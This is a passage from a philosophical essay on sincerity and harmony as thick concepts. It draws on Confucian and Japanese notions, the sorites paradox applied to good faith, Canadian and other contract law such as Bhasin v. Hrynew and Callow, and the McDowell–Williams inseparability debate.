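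Mencius adds that *cheng* is the Way of Heaven and that reflecting on it is the human Way. The *Zhongyong* (*Doctrine of the Mean*), a short Confucian classic, develops the idea. Heaven here is roughly the order behind nature and morality, and it is *cheng* because it is fully and constantly what it is. Confucius observes in the *Analects* that Heaven doesn't speak, though the seasons keep their course (17.19), so its sincerity can't consist in asserting what it believes. In the *Zhongyong*, a sage is *cheng* in the same way as Heaven and does what is right without effort or deliberation. Everyone else has to choose the good and hold on to it. *Cheng* in people is therefore an achievement of character, which most have reached only in part.

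This is why translators disagree about how to render *cheng* (誠). In the nineteenth century James Legge chose "sincerity", which suits a man who has stopped lying to himself but sounds absurd when applied to Heaven. Roger Ames and David Hall chose "creativity" in their *Zhongyong*, which suits Heaven, though the man has not obviously become creative. D. C. Lau has "being true" in his *Mencius*, and Andrew Plaks has "integral wholeness" in his *Zhongyong*. The character combines the sign for speech with one that means "complete", and the *Zhongyong* plays on the two when it describes *cheng* as self-completing.

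Trilling records that in early modern English people first applied "sincere" mainly to things. Sincere wine was wine that nobody had adulterated, and a sincere life was a sound or whole one. This older sense partly survives in modern usage. *On sincerity*, an essay on what the word suggests to its author, includes having one's different motivations work in harmony among the word's associations, and leaves open whether any single principle covers them all.

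*Xin* (信) is much easier to define precisely. It means being as good as one's word, and Confucius compares a person without it to a cart with no pin to fasten the yoke (*Analects* 2.22). On Searle's account, a promise is sincere or insincere at the moment the speaker makes it, but *xin* depends on what happens afterwards. If a borrower promises to pay on Friday, whether he keeps his word depends on whether he pays, not on whether he meant to when he promised. This makes *xin* fairly close to good faith, the legal standard of honest and fair dealing.

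*Xin* also has limits. In a story from the *Zhuangzi*, Wei Sheng arranged to meet a woman under a bridge. She didn't come, the river rose, and he held on to a pillar until he drowned. Mencius would not have admired Wei Sheng, because he held that great people are guided by what is right and so don't always keep their word (4B11).

The Japanese *makoto* covers truthful speech, but people also use it to praise wholehearted conduct. The seventeenth-century samurai scholar Yamaga Sokō defined it as what a person cannot help. Admirers of Saigō Takamori, who led a hopeless rebellion against the Japanese government in 1877, credit him with *makoto*, meaning that he held nothing back for himself. Because of this emphasis on conduct, a tactful person can have *makoto* while keeping most opinions private. The media scholar Andrew McStay has applied the same emphasis to technology that reads emotions.

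### People who deceive themselves

A man tells his friends that his girlfriend is faithful. He says it readily and thinks he believes it, but he has stopped asking where she goes on Thursdays, and at some level he knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* explains why this is puzzling: people who deceive themselves on purpose would have to be aware of their strategy to use it, but unaware of it to fall for it. Still, people do seem to manage it, and whether they count as sincere depends on which conception of sincerity is used.

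The philosopher Andreas Stokke would call the man sincere. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying and Insincerity* describes his view as one of "shallow insincerity", on which only conscious attitudes count. Speakers are insincere if they say something they consciously believe is false, whatever they believe deeper down. The reviewer finds this coherent because it ties insincerity to what people can be held responsible for.

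Unnsteinsson (2023), in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, argues that hidden attitudes sometimes matter more to sincerity than avowed ones. A speaker tells his personal assistant, who has to buy a birthday present for a friend called Peg, that a golden bathtub would be nice. He firmly believes that Peg should have one, but he would be ashamed to admit this even to himself, so he thinks of his remark as a mere suggestion. Unnsteinsson argues that the speaker has expressed the firm belief, and that this belief determines whether he was sincere. An assistant who bought a gold chaise longue instead would have misunderstood him. The argument applies only where the words fit both the hidden attitude and the avowed one, so it doesn't show that the boyfriend is insincere.

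According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Williams places the avoidance of wishful thinking and self-deception under Accuracy, so the boyfriend could have Sincerity and still be careless with the truth. Habermas's test compares the man's words with his behaviour, so his friends could find him insincere without accusing him of lying. In the Confucian *Great Learning*, making one's intentions *cheng* means not deceiving oneself, and one should dislike what is bad as directly as one dislikes a bad smell. Self-deception, which Stokke excuses, is the main way to fall short of this standard.

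Stokke's verdict seems fairer if the friends are deciding whether to blame the man. But his hidden belief matters more than his conscious one if they are deciding whether to rely on what he says about his girlfriend.

### A mourner and a dinner guest

A son loses his father. He wears the proper clothes, keeps the vigil, bows at the right moments and tells each visitor "We are heartbroken", as is customary. He knows that he feels no grief.

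The son's words are insincere on Searle's test and on Ridge's. Eriksson allows that a gesture such as a smile can be sincere or insincere, but whether the son's bows are insincere depends on what they express. They are insincere if they express grief, but not if they express respect and he does respect his father. Eriksson's communicative conception may not apply even to his words. If every family says "We are heartbroken" and nobody draws any conclusion from it, the son is in much the same position as the student in the examination.

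The son is most clearly insincere by Trilling's definition, because he avows a feeling he doesn't have. A visitor who followed Habermas could accept that everything the son did was appropriate and still doubt his sincerity, perhaps after hearing how rarely he had visited his father. Williams would care more about what the son said when his sister asked him privately how he felt.

Confucius would not have liked this funeral, because he preferred real grief to perfect formalities (*Analects* 3.4) and said that he could not bear to watch mourning without sorrow (3.26). But he didn't conclude that people who feel nothing should skip the rites. When his pupil Zai Wo said he would feel at ease with one year of mourning for a parent instead of three, Confucius told him to go ahead, then called him inhumane after he had left (17.21). Xunzi, the Confucian who distinguished harmony from fawning, thought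 that ritual restrains excessive feelings and strengthens inadequate ones. On this view the son is not yet *cheng*, but he may be making himself so by performing the rites. Someone who accepted only Trilling's definition could equally advise him to stay at home.

If the son promised his father a full funeral, he has shown *xin*, whatever he feels. He could have *makoto* too if he put himself entirely into the rites for his father's sake, but not if he was partly motivated by the inheritance.

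Suppose a dinner guest finds the cake dry but says "This is delicious". Searle and Ridge would both have to call her insincere. That need not be a criticism, and the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece on Stokke gives politeness as an example of insincere speech that may do no harm. Used this way, "insincere" is mostly descriptive and has lost much of the evaluation that makes sincerity a thick concept. On Habermas's scheme, the guest's remark is appropriate but neither true nor sincere.

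Trilling's English standard might excuse her, since a host who expects compliments from every guest isn't misled by hers. Readers of Rousseau might be stricter. According to The New York Review of Books, his *Confessions* cast doubt on the old assumption that sincerity and decorum went together.

The guest's compliment involves *xin* only if she adds that she will come again next Sunday. *Cheng* and *makoto* both depend on why she gave the compliment. Confucius distrusted clever words and an ingratiating manner (*Analects* 1.3), so a guest who wants a favour from the host does badly on both. A guest who has noticed how tired the host is and wants to be kind may well have *makoto*.

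### What an observer would have to see

After finding his pupil Zai Wo asleep in the daytime, Confucius said that he used to trust people to do what they said, but now he listened to them and watched what they did (*Analects* 5.10). Some modern philosophers agree that conduct is the better guide. *Substantial Self-Knowledge and the Necessity of Avowal* quotes Eric Schwitzgebel's suggestion that people's most important attitudes may lie in their overall patterns of action and reaction, in which case even their honest reports about themselves are poor evidence.

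What to watch for depends on the conception. The table applies each one to the mourning son.

| Conception | What would count against the son |
|---|---|
| Searle | Signs that he felt no grief when he said he did |
| Ridge and Stokke | Signs that he knew he felt none |
| Eriksson's communicative sincerity | Signs that he knew, and wanted the visitors to think otherwise |
| Habermas | Behaviour that doesn't fit his words, such as years of neglect |
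| Trilling | Signs that he displayed more than he felt |
| Williams | A habit of misleading people, over many occasions |
| *Cheng* | Different conduct when nobody is watching, or no effort to become better |
| *Xin* | A promise he didn't keep |
| *Makoto* | Half-hearted performance, or a private advantage he was after |

*Xin* is the only standard a stranger could easily check, by finding out what the son promised and what he did. Searle's test requires evidence of what the son felt at a particular moment, and Ridge's requires evidence of what he believed about that feeling. Williams and the Confucians would want someone to have known him for years before judging his sincerity.

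The same evidence can also support opposite judgements. Suppose the son's diary entry for the day of the funeral reads "Felt nothing. Said my lines. Ashamed of it." For Searle, Ridge and Stokke, this is close to proof that he was insincere. It has no bearing on whether he kept his promise to his father. A Confucian teacher might find it encouraging, because the son is not deceiving himself and wishes he were different.

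## Can a vague standard guide action?

The mourning son might be a borderline case of sincerity even for someone who knew everything he thought, felt and did. This raises the worry that nobody can follow a standard without a sharp boundary. Philosophers have argued about blurred boundaries since the fourth century BCE. Judges must apply standards that have them, because many legal systems require people to carry out their contracts in good faith, a standard much like sincerity.

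### Ten defects

A woman is selling a boat. She knows of ten hidden defects, all about equally serious. The buyer asks what is wrong with the boat, and she mentions *n* of them. If she mentions all ten, she has plainly acted in good faith, and if she mentions none, she plainly hasn't. One defect more or less doesn't seem enough to turn good faith into bad. But that thought leads to trouble:

- A seller who mentions 10 defects acts in good faith.
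- If a seller who mentions 10 acts in good faith, so does one who mentions 9.
- If a seller who mentions 9 acts in good faith, so does one who mentions 8.
- The same goes for every further step down to 0.
- Therefore a seller who mentions none acts in good faith.

This is a sorites argument, like the puzzle about the heap of grain. Each step uses only the rule that "P" and "if P, then Q" together give "Q". The same reasoning from the other end leads to the conclusion that a seller who mentions everything acts in bad faith. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the argument needs an ordered series in which neighbours differ only slightly, and a word that applies to the first member but not the last. If one defect seems more than a slight difference, the argument can use a thousand scratches instead.

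Most philosophers of vagueness think the argument contains a mistake, but they disagree about what it is. Supervaluationists hold that the way people use a vague word leaves several admissible places to draw the line. For example, competent speakers might set the minimum number of defects a seller has to mention anywhere from 4 to 8. A verdict is true if it holds wherever the line is admissibly drawn, false if it fails in every such case, and otherwise neither true nor false.

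| Defects mentioned | Admissible lines on which she passes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 9 or 10 | 5 of 5 | Good faith |
| 7 | 4 of 5 | Unsettled |
| 6 | 3 of 5 | Unsettled |
| 5 | 2 of 5 | Unsettled |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | Unsettled |
| 0 to 3 | 0 of 5 | Not good faith |

On each of these lines, exactly one step of the sorites argument is false. If the minimum is 6, for example, the false step is the one from 6 to 5. So it is true that some step is false, though no particular step is false on every line. Critics find this hard to accept, because supervaluationists have to say that there is a cut-off and yet that no number is truly the cut-off. The range from 4 to 8 also looks no sharper than the line it replaced, since it is unclear whether 3 is an admissible minimum too, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

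Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, think that there is one sharp line and that nobody can find out where it is. The line depends on how people use the words "good faith", but nobody knows all the facts about that use or how they determine the line. Suppose a seller must mention at least six defects to act in good faith. Williamson holds that people can know that a vague word applies only if it also applies in very slightly different cases. So a seller who mentions exactly six acts in good faith but can't know it, because five would have been too few. The theory preserves ordinary logic, in which every statement is true or false. But even its defenders admit that it is hard to believe in a boundary that nobody drew or can discover.

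Neither theory changes the verdict in clear cases, and on both the seller should keep well away from borderline ones. Supervaluationists can add that some comparisons hold even among borderline cases. On every admissible way of drawing the line, if mentioning six defects is enough, then mentioning seven is too. A seller in doubt can therefore improve her position by mentioning another.

The theories disagree about what a judge does in ruling for a seller who mentioned five defects. If there is a hidden line at six, the judge has made an error that nobody will ever detect, whereas if supervaluationists are right, the judge has settled something that the words left open. MacFarlane's *Vagueness as Indecision* offers a third view that suits a judge or a committee quite well, on which finding a word vague means being undecided about where to draw the line. Silk (2019), in *Theories of vagueness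 and theories of law*, argues that the choice between such theories matters less to law than many writers have supposed. This seems right for the seller at least, because on any of these theories nobody could have told her in advance exactly how many defects she had to mention.

Consulting her conscience instead of the law would not avoid the problem either. *Vague Value* gives the example of someone who can save either a friend or some strangers. It seems permissible to save the friend if there are only a few strangers, but not if there are very many, and thirteen may be a borderline case.

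Uncertainty that comes from context is simpler to resolve than uncertainty that comes from vagueness. Suppose the admissible cut-offs for how many defects a boat seller must mention run from 2 to 5 when the buyer is a dealer, and from 6 to 9 when he has never owned a boat. A seller who mentions five defects has done enough for the dealer on every admissible cut-off and too little for the novice on all of them. Anyone unsure whether she mentioned enough only needs to ask who the buyer was. But if she mentions seven to the novice, she has done enough on some admissible cut-offs and too little on others, and knowing more about him doesn't settle the case. Someone has to choose a cut-off, or have the authority to decide the case when it comes up.

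### Good faith in the law books

Legislators in Germany, Japan, China and the United States have written good faith into statutes. Judges in Canada outside Quebec developed it case by case until 2014, when the Supreme Court of Canada announced in *Bhasin v. Hrynew* a duty of honesty that applies to every contract.

| Source | What people have to do | What a judge can look at |
|---|---|---|
| German Civil Code, section 242 | Perform obligations as good faith requires, with regard to customary practice | The customs of the trade |
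| Japanese Civil Code, article 1(2) | Exercise rights and perform duties faithfully and sincerely | The text gives no further pointer |
| Chinese Civil Code, article 7 | Follow good faith, be honest and keep promises | Whether people told the truth and did what they promised |
| US Uniform Commercial Code | Be honest in fact and observe reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing | The party's honesty, and what reasonable traders do |
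| *Bhasin v. Hrynew* | Not lie or knowingly mislead the other party about matters directly linked to performing the contract | What one party led the other to believe |

The East Asian codes use the vocabulary of sincerity directly. The Japanese article combines *shingi*, which begins with the character for *xin* (keeping one's word), and *seijitsu*, which begins with the character for *makoto*. The Chinese term for good faith, *chengxin*, joins *cheng* and *xin*. Article 7 of the Chinese code also mentions honesty and promises. A stranger can check whether a boat seller kept a promise, so Chinese judges can apply the article without expecting the seller to practise Confucian self-cultivation.

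Lawyers elsewhere also try to avoid examining people's motives. Quebec lawyers distinguish a subjective side of good faith, which concerns a person's state of mind, from an objective side, which concerns the conduct that reasonable people accept. Someone who means no harm can satisfy the first and still fail the second. In *Bhasin*, Justice Cromwell warned judges not to use good faith as a pretext for examining the parties' motives. The duty he announced forbids people to mislead each other knowingly, so it depends on what a party knew but not on why they misled the other.

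The American definition of good faith first required only "honesty in fact", and the drafters later added reasonable commercial standards. A trader who hid rust, honestly believing that everyone does, could meet the old definition but not the new one. The code lets parties set their own standard of good faith in a contract, as long as it isn't manifestly unreasonable, but they can't agree to drop the requirement altogether. The boat seller and her buyer could agree, for instance, that she has to report whatever a surveyor has told her in the past five years, and both would then know what she had to disclose.

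### Groups of typical cases

The wording of section 242 alone could not guide a legal system, so German judges and scholars sort the decisions under it into *Fallgruppen*, groups of typical cases. One group covers people who contradict their own earlier conduct, such as a landlord who tells a tenant not to worry about a deadline and then evicts him for missing it. Another covers creditors whose long delay and conduct lead the debtor to reasonably believe they have given up their claim. A third covers people who demand something they would have to return immediately.

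New groups of cases can appear when circumstances change. In the inflation of 1923, German debtors tried to pay off old mortgages in marks that had become almost worthless. Nobody had foreseen this, but the country's highest civil court used the vague standard of good faith to let creditors demand more than the face value. In 2002, with decades of decisions to learn from, legislators added section 313 to the civil code, a more definite general rule about contracts whose basis has collapsed.

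Canadian decisions had also built up into groups. The legal scholar John McCamus identified three kinds of situation, and *Bhasin* gives an example of each. First, the parties have to cooperate when the contract can't work otherwise. The seller of a piece of land, for example, had to make reasonable efforts to get planning permission that only he could apply for. Second, a party with a discretion under the contract has to use it honestly and reasonably. A company that had leased out a helicopter with an option to buy at "reasonable fair market value" couldn't name any price it liked. Third, a party can't use a power under the contract to avoid its other duties. A man who regretted selling his land tried to cancel because his wife hadn't signed away her rights in it, but he lost because he had never asked her to.

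The American scholar Robert Summers concluded from groups like these that good faith has no single positive meaning and is best understood as an "excluder", a term that rules out various kinds of bad faith. People often find it easier to agree on a list of failures than on a definition. Hospital staff who can't define harmony in a surgical team might still agree that it rules out both humiliating a nurse who raises a concern and going along with whatever the senior surgeon says.

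### From lies to silence

The cases that follow *Bhasin* show how far judges can make a vague standard precise, and where it stays vague. Harish Bhasin had an agency in Alberta that sold education savings plans for Can-Am. Their three-year contract renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice. A competitor, Larry Hrynew, wanted to take over Bhasin's agency, and Can-Am came to favour this. Can-Am also appointed Hrynew to audit its agencies, which would give him access to Bhasin's confidential records.

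Can-Am told the provincial securities regulator in June 2000 that Bhasin would be working under Hrynew, but didn't tell Bhasin. When he asked about the merger that August, an official answered evasively. The company also repeatedly told him, falsely, that Hrynew had to keep the audit information confidential. Bhasin refused the audit, and in May 2001 Can-Am gave notice that it wouldn't renew his contract. He lost the value of his business, and most of his sales agents went to Hrynew.

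Can-Am had the right not to renew, and its behaviour fitted none of the existing groups. Seven judges unanimously created a new duty of honest performance and awarded Bhasin 87,000 dollars, the value of his business. Justice Cromwell described the duty as clear and easy to apply. He contrasted it with a duty to disclose, which he did not impose. A tenant with a monthly lease who decides in January to leave in September doesn't have to tell the landlord until proper notice is due in August, even though the landlord would like to know sooner.

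After 2014, it was clear that lying about the performance of a contract was a breach and that merely keeping quiet was not. The next important case, the Supreme Court of Canada's *C.M. Callow Inc. v. Zollinger* (2020), fell between the two. Callow, a contractor, had a two-year winter maintenance contract with a group of condominium corporations, which could end it for any reason on ten days' notice. Early in 2013 they decided to end it, but they didn't tell Callow, even while discussing a renewal that spring and summer. Callow thought they were happy with the work and did extra jobs for free in the hope of keeping their business. They gave notice in September, too late for Callow to find other work for that winter.

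The trial judge found that the condominiums had actively deceived Callow. Ontario's Court of Appeal reversed the decision because it held that any deception concerned a future contract, not the existing one. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's award. Justice Kasirer, writing for five of the nine judges, held that a party can mislead without telling an outright lie, through half-truths, omissions and sometimes even silence. The condominiums didn't have to announce their decision, but once they had given Callow a false impression, they had to correct it. Three other judges agreed that Callow should win but disagreed with the majority about how to calculate damages.

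Justice Côté dissented. She thought it "far from obvious" when silence knowingly misleads someone, and wanted the duty to stay as simple as Cromwell had made it sound. She would have required people to correct a mistake only if their own active conduct had materially contributed to it, and she didn't think the condominiums had misled Callow about their right to cancel. Her complaint has some force, because the majority settled one hard case but said the next will depend heavily on its facts. But her own test wouldn't have removed the difficulty, because "materially contributed" also has borderline cases.

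The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Recent Developments in the Law of Good Faith* reports that in 2025 an Ontario judge applied the duty of honesty to the buyer of a dental practice who had signed only a letter of intent, most of which wasn't binding. In another case that year, Ontario's Court of Appeal set out some limits to good faith. Jordaan (2025), in *Icetrading Inc v Trayanov, 2025 ONCA 793*, presents that case as a warning against "palm tree justice", the lawyers' phrase for judges deciding whatever strikes them as fair.

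None of these judges drew a line by counting, the approach suggested by the sorites argument. The boat seller spoke before there was any contract, so the law of misrepresentation would apply, but it treats half-truths in much the same way. A seller who mentions three defects as though there were no others may mislead the buyer more than one who mentions none and says "I'm not going to describe its condition, so have it surveyed". The number of defects mentioned is therefore not the only thing that matters, and mentioning one more is not always safer. A judge who asks what impression the seller created will still meet borderline cases, but will correctly classify many sellers whom a judge counting defects would get wrong.

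### Rules and standards

Legislators could replace good faith with precise rules, at least for boat sales. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers decide before people act, from standards, whose content courts decide afterwards. Rules are more expensive to write, because someone has to investigate the subject in advance, but standards are more expensive to apply, because sellers, their lawyers and eventually judges have to work out what they require.

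Suppose a detailed disclosure rule for boat sales costs $500,000 to write and $100 to apply to each sale, while the standard "sellers must act in good faith" costs $20,000 to write and $900 to apply. The rule costs $480,000 more to write but saves $800 per sale, so it becomes cheaper overall after 600 sales. People sell boats often, and boats go wrong in familiar ways, so a standard form covering the hull, engine and wiring is probably worth writing. But companies rarely appoint someone to audit a competitor he hopes to take over, as happened in Bhasin, and a detailed rule for that situation would have gone unused until that case.

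People often object that rules cover too much or too little. The form would be a nuisance to someone selling a canoe, and might omit the one thing wrong with a racing yacht. Kaplow points out that how detailed a law is doesn't depend on when its content is decided. A more complex rule could require different forms for canoes and yachts, and a judge can apply a standard crudely. The calculation above also leaves out the harm from wrong decisions. If dishonest sellers go unpunished because they ticked every box on the form, a standard may be worth using even though it costs more.

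### Guidance and fair warning

Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, holds that vague language makes some legal requirements indeterminate, and that this indeterminacy is not trivial and lawmakers can't eliminate it. But it affects only some requirements. Can-Am could have known that it shouldn't lie to Bhasin, even if people disagreed about whether it could stay silent. In later work Endicott argues that vagueness can even be an advantage. A precise line can be more arbitrary than a vague one, and a vague standard can leave a decision to someone better placed to make it. It can also encourage people to settle matters between themselves, as the boat seller and her buyer did when they agreed on the surveyor's reports.

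Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, defends standards on different grounds. His main example is a law requiring drivers to keep to a reasonable speed, which an Ohio court considered in 1917. A driver passing a school on a wet afternoon can obey a limit of 30 miles an hour by looking at her speedometer, but to obey the reasonable-speed law she has to think about the rain, the children and her brakes. Waldron argues that the law still guides her, because it directs her reasoning about how to drive. He thinks this respects her dignity as an intelligent agent as much as a rule does, though in a different way.

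Waldron seems right that this is guidance, but the driver isn't the only person who has to apply the law. *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* gives as the main case against words like "reasonable" and "excessive" that officials may apply them differently from how people apply them to themselves. The chapter also observes that the indeterminacy of such words is not vagueness in the philosophers' sense. A police officer and a driver who disagree about whether 28 miles an hour was reasonable may put different values on safety and on getting home. Good faith has both problems. How many defects a seller has to mention is vague, but whether she owes a careless buyer any help at all is a dispute about fairness, which supervaluationism won't resolve. For harmony and sincerity too, such disputes are probably a greater obstacle to guidance than the lack of a sharp line.

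Under the US Constitution, courts can strike down vague laws, partly because of the worry about officials. In 1926 the US Supreme Court condemned any law so vague that people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Jonathan Varat describes two of the dangers in an encyclopedia entry on the doctrine. People may be punished without fair warning, and police, prosecutors, judges and juries can interpret the law as they please. Courts apply the doctrine selectively. McCarl notes that they routinely reject vagueness challenges to economic regulations, even ones with criminal penalties, and that this has no obvious connection with how vague the regulations are. Some scholars call the doctrine a fig leaf for the judges' own values.

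The seriousness of the objection depends on the penalty and on who enforces the standard. Can-Am had to pay for the harm its lies had caused, and it hardly seems to have deserved a clearer warning. A law that imprisoned people for disturbing social harmony would be much worse, because the police could use it against almost anyone who complained.

Vagueness can also help people evade a standard. In *Brown v. Board of Education*, the US Supreme Court ordered officials to desegregate schools "with all deliberate speed". Ten years later, hardly any Black children in the Deep South went to school with white children. The philosopher Roy Sorensen argues that vagueness has no useful function in law at all. He thinks its supposed benefits come from generality instead. The word "vehicle" is general because it covers many objects, and it would still cover many if it had no borderline cases. He adds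 that judges who decide borderline cases are lying, because they state as fact something that nobody could know. If he is right, judges would have to be insincere to decide borderline cases under a law of sincerity. Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, argues that Sorensen is wrong both about vagueness having no function and about judges lying. The charge of lying seems unfair if a verdict partly settles what the parties owe each other and the judge says so openly, because the judge isn't then pretending to have discovered it.

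### What a court has and a designer lacks

German and Canadian judges can apply good-faith clauses fairly consistently because of existing institutions. The designers of an online marketplace could write "Sellers must deal sincerely with buyers" into its terms, and the clause would be no vaguer than article 7 of the Chinese code, but they would have to build such institutions themselves to apply it as consistently.

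Precedent settles some cases that were unclear. After *Callow*, a Canadian business that has encouraged a contractor to expect a renewal knows that it can't let him go on expecting one once it has decided not to renew. Giving reasons shows people which facts made the difference. If the marketplace removes a listing and says only that it was insincere, other sellers can't tell whether the problem was the rust that the seller left out or the phrase "no known faults". Appeals allow someone else to correct a bad decision, and Callow needed a second appeal because he lost the first. A court also hears both sides before it decides, which makes it less likely to overlook an innocent explanation.

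All this is slow and expensive. Bhasin waited more than 13 years after Can-Am's notice for his 87,000 dollars, and no marketplace could handle thousands of complaints a week this way. The marketplace's designers would do better to turn the most common problems into rules, such as a box to tick for each known fault. They could keep the general standard for complaints that the boxes don't cover and give those to a person. That person would have to publish the reasons for each decision, with the names removed, and let the seller appeal to someone else.

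## Can someone apply these concepts without sharing the values behind them?

The person who rules on difficult complaints for the marketplace probably has some sense of why honest dealing matters, but designers who work for people in another culture may not care about the value their clients want them to serve. Suppose a furniture company in Shandong hires a consultant from Oslo to write software that warns managers when a meeting has slipped from harmony (*he*) into conformity (*tong*). She thinks harmony is overrated. The founder, who reads the *Analects* every morning, gives her transcripts of 40 past meetings, 25 of which he has marked *he* and 15 *tong*. She has to work out from these how he would mark the next one.

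In the 1980s, the philosophers John McDowell and Bernard Williams argued that nobody could apply these concepts just by looking for neutral features, such as the number of objections. But they didn't think an outsider had to share the insiders' values. *From thick to thin* (Elstein and Hurka, 2009) quotes a passage in which McDowell sees no difficulty with an outsider who doesn't admire what the community admires. He thought the outsider did at least have to try to make sense of that admiration.

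### The inseparability argument

McDowell and Williams were attacking the idea that a thick concept is a neutral description with an approval (or disapproval) added. Their argument can run as follows:

1. If a thick concept were a neutral description plus an approval, the description would fit exactly the things the concept applies to.
2. Someone who had mastered only the description could then apply the concept to new cases as insiders do, without understanding why insiders value those things.
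3. But the things the concept applies to share no pattern that anyone could see from outside the insiders' evaluative outlook.
4. So someone who had mastered only a neutral description couldn't apply the concept to new cases as insiders do.
5. Therefore a thick concept isn't a neutral description plus an approval.

Philosophers call the third step shapelessness. Väyrynen gives a shorter version of the argument that takes the fourth step as a premise, and notes that many philosophers think shapelessness explains why that step is plausible.

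The consultant soon has a problem of this kind. Her first rule is that a meeting is *he* if somebody objected to the plan. This sorts most of the transcripts correctly, but it wrongly counts a *tong* meeting where the manager had asked his deputy beforehand to object to something trivial. She adds that the objection must change the plan, which excludes a *he* meeting where the manager answered a serious objection well and kept his plan. So she also accepts objections that get an answer of at least two minutes, but this lets in a *tong* meeting where the manager spent ten minutes humiliating the person who had objected. All three rules miss a *he* meeting where nobody objected because the manager had dealt with everyone's worries the week before. She could say that in all the *he* meetings people gave each objection the weight it deserved, but "deserved" is an evaluation, and she wants a neutral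 description.

Two meetings can't differ in harmony unless they also differ in some other way, such as who spoke or what they meant. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience, but it doesn't help her much. McDowell accepted it, but pointed out that it guarantees only a difference between a harmonious meeting and an unharmonious one. The harmonious meetings may still have no neutral feature in common. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, uses tact as an example. It can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, or to stay and draw attention to oneself. It can even be tactful to interrupt someone rudely, if this stops them from making a blunder.

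The argument works less well for some kinds of sincerity. Someone who saw nothing good in sincerity could check as well as anyone else whether speakers mean what they say (Searle's test) or keep their promises (*xin*). *Cheng* is much more like harmony, because it requires an understanding of what is good.

Even for harmony, three failed rules are weak evidence that no rule would work, since a later one might succeed. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen finds no direct argument in the literature for shapelessness, the view that no such rule exists. McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against that view.

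### Hare and Blackburn

R. M. Hare thought the two parts could be separated. On his view, if the founder calls a meeting good because it has certain neutral features, consistency requires him to call any other meeting with those features good. A neutral word for those features would therefore pick out the same meetings as *he*, and the consultant could use it without approving of anything. Hare rejects the third step of the argument, and would have told the consultant to keep looking for a better rule.

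The way people change their use of words gives Hare some support. If enthusiasts for free markets started to use "selfish" as a compliment, others would still understand them. If they started to use it for generous acts, hardly anyone would. Hare concluded that the description is more firmly attached to a thick term than the evaluation is. But a description can be firmly attached without being complete enough to settle every new case.

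Simon Blackburn, who once held a view like Hare's, later allowed the attitude to affect which things a word covers. His example is a group of people who say "fat" with a sneer. Roberts quotes him as saying that they might spare the tenor Luciano Pavarotti because he was "so transcendentally uncontemptible in other ways". An outsider who noticed that everyone they sneered at was fat would wrongly predict that they would sneer at Pavarotti. On this view the description and the attitude are separate, but the outsider needs to understand both. Roberts points out that Blackburn can escape the argument only if nobody can list all the reasons for making exceptions. Otherwise, someone could add them to "fat" and produce the complete neutral description that the argument rules out.

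Blackburn also thought that people need to separate a concept's parts to criticise it. He objected to men who call grown women "cute" and thereby admire them for seeming childlike and unthreatening. He argued that nobody could say the look doesn't deserve admiration if the two couldn't be separated. Väyrynen replies on behalf of the other side that critics don't need a complete neutral description of the look. They only need to know roughly what kind of appearance "cute" refers to, and to deny that anything of that kind makes a woman admirable. The consultant could criticise the company's idea of *he* in the same way, even if she never found a rule that matched all 40 transcripts.

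### Evaluations that help fix the description

Elstein and Hurka accept that nobody can tell which things a thick concept covers without making evaluations, but they deny that this makes its descriptive and evaluative parts inseparable. In their view, McDowell and Williams considered only the crudest way of separating them, in which the neutral description alone determines what the concept covers and approval is added afterwards.

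They suggest two better ways. In the first, the description gives only the general kind of feature that matters, and people have to evaluate to find the particular features. "Distributively just", for example, means roughly that something is good and that it has some unspecified features, as a distribution, that make any distribution good. One person may think the feature is equality and another may think it is reward according to merit, but they are using the same concept because they both mean whatever makes a distribution good. Someone who called an act "distributively just" because it was generous would be misusing the words.

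The second way puts another evaluation inside the description. Integrity involves sticking to a goal despite temptation, but a man who goes on collecting beer mats while the Nazis take power doesn't show integrity, because his goal isn't important enough. To know who has integrity, one has to know which goals are worth sticking to. Elstein and Hurka deal with cruelty in the same way. Hilary Putnam had objected that cruelty can't just mean causing deep suffering, because surgeons before anaesthetics caused plenty of suffering without being cruel. He added that someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them using their talent may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka reply that cruelty means causing something bad, either because one wants to or because one doesn't care, which excludes the surgeons and includes the corrupter.

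An analysis of harmony along these lines might say:

> An arrangement is harmonious if it is good and has some features that make any arrangement with them good. These features concern how different parties fit together so that each can live well.

The words "live well" are the evaluative part of the description. The two neighbours who disagreed about the village settlement could both accept this analysis and still disagree about which features make such arrangements good. The analysis would also explain the consultant's difficulties. She knew that *he* had something to do with how people handle objections, but not which ways of handling them the founder thought good.

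Jonathan Dancy objects that he doesn't understand how a word could have too little descriptive meaning to settle what it covers, since any amount of description covers something. Elstein and Hurka answer that the descriptive part of "distributively just" covers all distributions, while the whole term covers only the just ones. This seems a complete answer, but the order of explanation is more of a problem. Elstein and Hurka need people to be able to judge goals and lives good before they judge whether anyone has integrity or lives in harmony. That fits Leung's view that harmony comes from benevolence. It fits Chenyang Li's view less well, because he puts harmony at the centre of Confucian ethics and might explain living well partly in terms of harmony, which would make the analysis circular.

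Roberts argues that shapelessness alone does not establish inseparability. Someone could hold that harmonious meetings share no neutral pattern and still think that "harmonious" means "good because of how people fit together". Defenders of inseparability must also say that calling a meeting harmonious is itself an evaluation, not a way of calling it good. Few of the founder's markings would depend on which of these views the consultant accepted.

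### Approval conveyed in use

So far everyone except perhaps Blackburn has assumed that the approval is part of the word's meaning. Väyrynen thinks that people usually convey it by using the word instead, much as someone who says "I don't regret joining the party" conveys that they joined. Someone who calls a meeting harmonious is mainly saying what it was like, and takes it for granted that such meetings tend to be good.

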